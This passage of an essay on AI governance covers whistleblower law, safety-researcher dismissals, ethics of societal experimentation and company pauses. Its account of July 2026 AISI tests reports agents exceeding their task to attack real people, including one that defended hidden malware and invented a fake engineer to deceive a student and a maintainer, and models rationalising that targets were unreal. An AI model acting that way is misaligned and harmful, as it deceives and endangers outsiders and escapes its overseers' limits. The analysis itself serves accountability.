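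The law's high thresholds for catastrophic risk limit the protection considerably. A safety researcher who foresaw only a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal could not have relied on the second ground.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for punishing her. This rule helps an employee who has no access to the discussions in which her managers decided to dismiss her. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that courts may award her lawyers' fees.

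Earlier drafts of California's whistleblower law covered employees generally. Khalid (2026) reports in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that internet freedom advocates argue the final version is too weak to protect whistleblowers effectively. The final version also appears to leave out the staff of contractors such as Irregular, which ran the tests in which several models reached real companies.

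The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, but it appears not to have left committee. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. They could take a complaint to the Department of Labor and later to a federal court, and could win their jobs back with double back pay. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

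### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers on which a large laboratory trains its models. She notices that an unreleased model runs overnight with permission to change training code, and that the system deletes its logs after three days, so nobody could reconstruct what the model had done the week before. She thinks this could lead to a catastrophe, but no law sets a minimum time for keeping logs.

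Her job does not include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so SB 53 probably does not cover her. She might argue that whoever controls a model's permissions is managing risk in practice, but she could lose her job if a court read the definition more narrowly. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every role, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

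An employee who sees her company deleting records of what its internal agents do should read its published safety framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow. If the company promises there to keep records of everything the agents do, deleting them breaks the promise and probably the law, and the general whistleblower statute would then protect her if she reported it to the authorities or to a manager. If the company promises only to maintain "appropriate oversight", she has much less to rely on. Precise promises therefore give staff more protection, which is also a reason for the company's lawyers to prefer vague ones.

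If she finds no broken promise, her position depends on whom she tells:

| Whom she tells | Her own protection | Protection for a covered colleague who reports the same danger |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the safety team | Company policy only | SB 53, if the colleague has reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk |
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Probably none under SB 53 | The same |
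| An embedded evaluator | Whatever the company's rules allow | The same company rules; SB 53 does not list evaluators |
| A journalist | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |

Her safest course is to tell a colleague on the safety team, since this keeps the information inside the company. The colleague could then lawfully take it to the attorney general, but only if he or she agreed that the danger was serious enough. At Anthropic she could also speak to METR's team, because the company allows staff to share most information with it. At OpenAI she could do so only if the company had made her available for interview, and only within the terms of an assessment.

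She would take a greater risk if she went to the attorney general herself. American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, but she doesn't suspect a violation. She can still ask her own lawyer for confidential advice. The federal bill would largely solve her problem, since it covers every employee and does not require the danger to be illegal.

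### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR and gave him no details, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He added that talking to METR was his job.

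OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter described. It denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the firings (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

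Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones while looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. They found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

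Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The three were safety researchers, so they probably had a stronger claim than my engineer to be covered employees. But SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so the law would not have protected a conversation with METR. A company can therefore invite evaluators in and still decide afterwards that an employee told them too much.

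Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Employees would then know in advance what they could say, and the company could cite a specific rule if someone broke it. A law that requires embedded evaluators should also add them to the list of protected recipients.

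xAI faces a related claim. A former engineer sued it in June 2026, alleging that it had dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to pace AI development. They want an international effort to slow the technology down so that safety research can keep up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, records that the letter had 1,386 signatures by early October and that Wang, who signed it, guessed this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier laboratories. If she is right, those laboratories employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. The signers are not a random sample of staff. Some colleagues may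 have disagreed with the letter, while others may have agreed but feared for their careers.

An employee can sign such a letter without revealing a secret, so it is one of the safer ways to speak. For the same reason, outsiders learn from it what staff believe but very little about what they have seen. The anonymous employees who described unreleased models to Axios in November gave more detail, but readers could not check it. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserves "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A congressional committee could summon them and take sensitive evidence in private. Employees who testified under a summons could also defend themselves much better against a charge of breaking confidentiality than those who had called a reporter.

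## Public consent and who decides

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had chosen to work on frontier AI, but the people and organisations that AI agents attacked that summer had no choice about being involved. Doctors may not normally try a new drug on patients without their consent. Some scholars think similar rules should apply when a company or a government tries a new technology on the public.

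### Society as a laboratory

Scientists are allowed to make mistakes in the laboratory that other people would have to answer for. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, trace this freedom to royal privileges of the seventeenth century and argue that it depends on two conditions. Work in the laboratory must have little or no effect outside it, and scientists must be able to withdraw a failed theory before it changes anything in society. Neither condition holds perfectly, but the arrangement has let scientists learn quickly from failure.

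The sociologists Krohn and Weyer argue that more and more research breaks the first condition. No laboratory can show what small doses of a chemical do to a large population over decades, or how a complicated machine performs with real operators in real conditions. People find out by using the chemical or machine. This use produces new knowledge, although the makers usually describe it as applying tested knowledge, and the public suffers the consequences of any error. Krohn and Weyer link this "experimental society" to Beck's risk society.

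One of their cases is dioxin, a by-product of making certain weedkillers and wood preservatives. In 1949 workers at a Monsanto plant in West Virginia developed a skin disease after an accident. Workers at the Boehringer plant in Hamburg developed the same disease during normal production. A scientist at the University of Hamburg identified the poison, which harmed a rabbit's ear at a concentration of 0.001 per cent. Boehringer changed its process and in 1957 told manufacturers worldwide about the danger and the remedy.

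The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Demand was strong, so manufacturers expanded production using the old method, and by 1962 customers were reporting the disease too. During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a mixture that included one of these weedkillers, and American experts collected data there showing that it caused birth defects. A brief in a later lawsuit claimed that Dow had done no research on long-term exposure, but Krohn and Weyer reply that the exposure itself served as that research.

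For Krohn and Weyer, an experiment requires a hypothesis about future events, a situation in which someone can observe the effects, and an organised research effort. Different people can supply these, so a careless company can be part of an experiment that others observe, even if it did not intend one. Nobody at Dow, for example, set out to study birth defects. The sociologist Brian Wynne objected that society cannot learn from a test of assumptions that nobody has stated or even noticed. By his standard, some of Krohn and Weyer's cases look more like accidents that scientists studied afterwards.

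Frontier AI fits the thesis more easily because laboratories decide in advance what to measure, record what their agents do and pay people to study the records. In the summer of 2026, the effects spread beyond the laboratories. The dioxin case also shows that a warning may achieve little if it goes to companies with no duty to act on it.

### Why individual consent is not enough

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains why medicine's rule of informed consent does not transfer well to new technologies, even if those technologies are seen as experiments on society. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed the rule for engineering in a 1983 textbook.

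Nobody can list everyone a new technology may affect, and if all of them had to consent, any one of them could block it, however much the others stood to gain. In medicine, the risk falls mainly on the patient who accepts it, but an explosion at a chemical plant would harm neighbours whether or not they had agreed to the risk, so the plant would need everyone's agreement. If each of a million residents independently had a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 22,000. Consent must also be informed, and the makers of a new technology cannot tell people about risks they have not discovered.

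Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel points out that they did not say whether the group had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again give each member a veto. A majority vote is no longer individual consent, though it may be a fair procedure.

He therefore goes back to four principles of medical ethics: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. He compares them with three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and rewrites the codes' requirements for technology, which gives him 16 conditions. They replace individual consent with requirements that people are informed and that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. A majority could still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so other conditions give those affected a say, a way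 out and a fair share of the benefits. Each condition binds unless a weightier moral reason overrides it, and he does not intend the list as a checklist.

### The British tests on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in July 2026 that shows how demanding these conditions are. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

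In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* describes the most serious case from the student's point of view. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old in Texas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to improve his record. He noticed hidden malware in a change that a user called miraholt31 had proposed to a network-scanning program, and he posted a warning. The agent behind the account replied that the change was harmless. It then invented a German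 engineer, Lena Brandt, who agreed with it and pressed the program's maintainer to accept the change. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked the code with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It informed GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and said it had found no resulting real-world harm. The public learned of the activity 10 days after it began, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach.

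| Van de Poel's condition | The runs of July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Simulations could have shown much of the behaviour | Probably not |
| 2. Monitoring, with respect for privacy | General security monitoring caught the traffic, but nothing watched the runs live | Partly |
| 3. Ability and willingness to stop | AISI stopped within an hour of the alert | Yes, once it noticed |
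| 4. Containment as far as reasonably possible | The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, but the internet was open | No |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | AISI kept access open as models became more capable | No |
| 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | AISI could change its methods and did | Yes |
| 7. No damage to resilience | Volunteer reviewers stopped the attack, but many such attacks could wear them out | Uncertain |
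| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | The tests were meant to find dangers before wide release | Yes |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | AISI designed and ran the test, and accepted that it had to change its methods | Mostly |
| 10. Subjects are informed | They learned of the test only afterwards | No |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | AISI is part of a government department, but reported no specific approval | Partly |
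| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | They did not know it existed | No |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Demir could stop replying, but did not know what he was leaving | No |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | The agent chose its own targets | No |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Everyone may benefit; a few volunteers carried the burden | No |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind; no compensation reported | Mostly |

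Van de Poel wrote his conditions for technologies that spread through society with no single experimenter in charge. AISI had full control over its test, so it could have met more of them than most developers could.

AISI's later work makes the first condition harder to defend. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation and again saw the model attack. It often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. By late September AISI was also using simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for similar attacks. With hindsight, AISI knew by then what kind of attack to simulate.

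Containment was the clearest failure. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It could have applied the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. The prompt error does not fully explain the attacks, because agents sometimes went too far even with correct instructions.

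AISI could not have asked for Demir's consent because it did not know its agent would encounter him. But the test did not need him. Psychologists sometimes don't tell volunteers a study's purpose because the result depends on their not knowing, and that can be a strong reason to override the duty to inform. Nothing AISI planned to measure depended on deceiving a stranger. The remedy was therefore to keep strangers out of the test, which is simpler than finding a way to get their consent.

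AISI's public ownership makes the case harder to judge. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer to Parliament, so it has some democratic authority to test dangerous models, which no company has. It also had no product to sell. But a general mandate to test models does not include approval to expose outsiders to them, and a British institution has no mandate from a student in Texas. The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that regulated DNA research avoided this problem because the people most at risk were its own residents.

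Any legal claim would also be awkward. *For the General Counsel*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, suggests that a breach of GitHub's terms of use may be the most immediate basis for one, but that claim would belong to GitHub and would not help Demir or the maintainer.

The British case suggests that a public experimenter can fail outsiders in much the same way as a private one. But AISI explained itself much better afterwards. It described its mistakes within a week of finding them and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

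### Decisions that companies take alone

A minister can order AISI to change its tests, but few governments have comparable power over the tests a laboratory runs. Beck called this subpolitics, meaning decisions that shape society but are made outside parliaments and governments, for example in laboratories and firms. He observed in *Risk Society* that parliaments debate taxes at length, yet technologies that change work, health and family life usually arrive without a vote. His most extreme example was medicine, where doctors carried out in-vitro fertilisation before the public had properly discussed whether it wanted the technique. People accepted such changes because they regarded them as progress.

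Beck thought ordinary citizens, as well as experts and companies, could take part in subpolitics. He later wrote about the 1995 boycott in which German motorists helped force Shell to abandon its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil-storage platform, in the Atlantic. The boycott helped defeat a plan that Britain's elected government had approved.

By Beck's definition, a company's decision to stop can be as subpolitical as its decision to go ahead. OpenAI made several decisions to stop in 2026. In August, Axios reported that it had paused, for two weeks, training aimed at deployment. In September, after an agent got past its network filters, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training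 company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

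These decisions probably made outsiders safer, and they came much faster than legislation could have. They still fit Beck's description, because the companies chose when to stop, what their decisions would cover and what would count as safe enough to resume. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, kept it from customers but did not by itself prevent staff from using it internally. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so it will also judge whether it has met its own conditions.

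Even a cautious decision affects people who had no part in it. WSOC-TV reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that size. Governments treat this lead as a matter of national security, yet a company decided how much of it to risk for safety. A patient waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover could also object to the delay.

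Politics did influence these choices. OpenAI's pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face became public and members of Congress began asking questions. Beck would have expected this, since he thought courts, the media and critics inside the professions should act as checks on subpolitics. The researchers' objections to GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that internal criticism can work. But journalists and politicians can only react to what they know, and OpenAI's warning signs in May and June brought no outside pressure because nobody outside the company had heard of them.

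### Boards, a trust and a foundation

A company's board can overrule its chief executive, but an ordinary board answers to shareholders, who may lose money when a model is delayed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because Common Dreams reports that Amodei published his essay that night, presumably after trading had closed.

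Anthropic tried to make its board somewhat more independent of its investors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the founders were ceding control of the board to a group of experts who would gain only limited financial benefit from the company's success. Under the original design, this group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would choose a majority of the directors within about four years, and existing trustees would choose new trustees after consulting the company. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

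The trust can therefore hold Anthropic's management to account in Bovens's sense, since directors can question and replace executives. It is much less clear who can hold the trustees to account. Organisations that Anthropic's models have hacked can't appoint a trustee, remove one or demand an explanation.

OpenAI's history shows that formal power over a laboratory may be hard to use. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its employees and its main investor, Microsoft.

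OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation after a restructuring in October 2025. It kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. It also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so the money it has for charity depends on the company's success. At the time, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which made it harder for the foundation's board to act as an independent check on the company's.

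The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the foundation as a charity, and both negotiated safety commitments before they let the restructuring proceed. They are elected and can investigate, so the foundation is answerable to someone outside the company, which the original design of Anthropic's trust did not clearly provide for. But only voters in those two states elect them, and the Australian public has no comparable representative.

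### Four views on who should decide

Amodei makes the best-developed case for letting companies lead, although he also wants legislation. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and some people take jobs there because of it. He asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is some evidence that good practices spread. Companies also know their models better than any legislature does and can stop a training run the same day. If they agreed on common limits, a company would no longer fall behind by being careful.

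Amodei concedes that this method works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Another weakness of competition for staff is that it rewards practices applicants can see, and they know little about how a laboratory uses its unreleased models. An agreement between companies would have the same problem unless someone could check compliance and punish a company that broke it.

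Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks only the state can do that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He expects evaluators who lack the legal backing of bank examiners to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also thinks that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

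Karpf's point about pay also applies to the government inspectors he proposes, who would have the same reason to leave. A law could make them wait several years before joining a laboratory, but that would make recruitment harder. His stronger point is that a legislature can give an inspector rights that a company cannot withdraw. Amodei has since moved closer to this view by asking for agencies with power to block dangerous models. But according to Common Dreams, the industry's draft bill of October, which Anthropic's lobbyists promoted, would have restricted that power unless a model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Legislators who depend on companies for technical knowledge may pass the companies' rules.

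Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, so neither companies nor regulators could decide to allow it. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff edge, who has to brake and not merely slow down. Van de Poel's conditions give this position considerable support, because if people lost control of a superintelligent system, nobody could stop the experiment, withdraw from it or compensate the victims.

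A ban needs a threshold that officials can enforce. Models already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so a court would have to decide which abilities count. A regulator also might not discover that a model had crossed the threshold until someone had built it. Limiting the computing power used in training would avoid this, but it would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that were trained more efficiently. Amodei objects that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An American statute could not stop them, so a lasting ban would probably require a treaty that each side could verify.

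The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord, and has moved against state AI laws. Some critics of the largest companies also oppose strict rules, because they expect such rules to protect those companies from smaller competitors. The best argument for minimal rules comes from a problem that van de Poel takes from the British scholar David Collingridge. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Legislators who act early may therefore ban the wrong things, and learning from small mistakes may work better than predicting large ones.

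But Van de Poel's version of learning by trial and error requires small steps, close monitoring and the ability to stop before the technology becomes entrenched. A voluntary system guarantees none of these, and companies racing one another have reasons to take large steps. The mistakes must also be survivable, and someone has to tell the public about them. Minimal rules would be easier to defend if they at least required laboratories to report what went wrong.

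Any national law would still leave many of the people affected without a say. A British AI agent deceived a student in Texas, and an American one entered an Australian government website, so neither victim had a vote in the country that could have prevented the incident. Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Similar arrangements between more countries could at least ensure that the governments of those affected heard about an incident promptly, though they would not give foreigners a vote.
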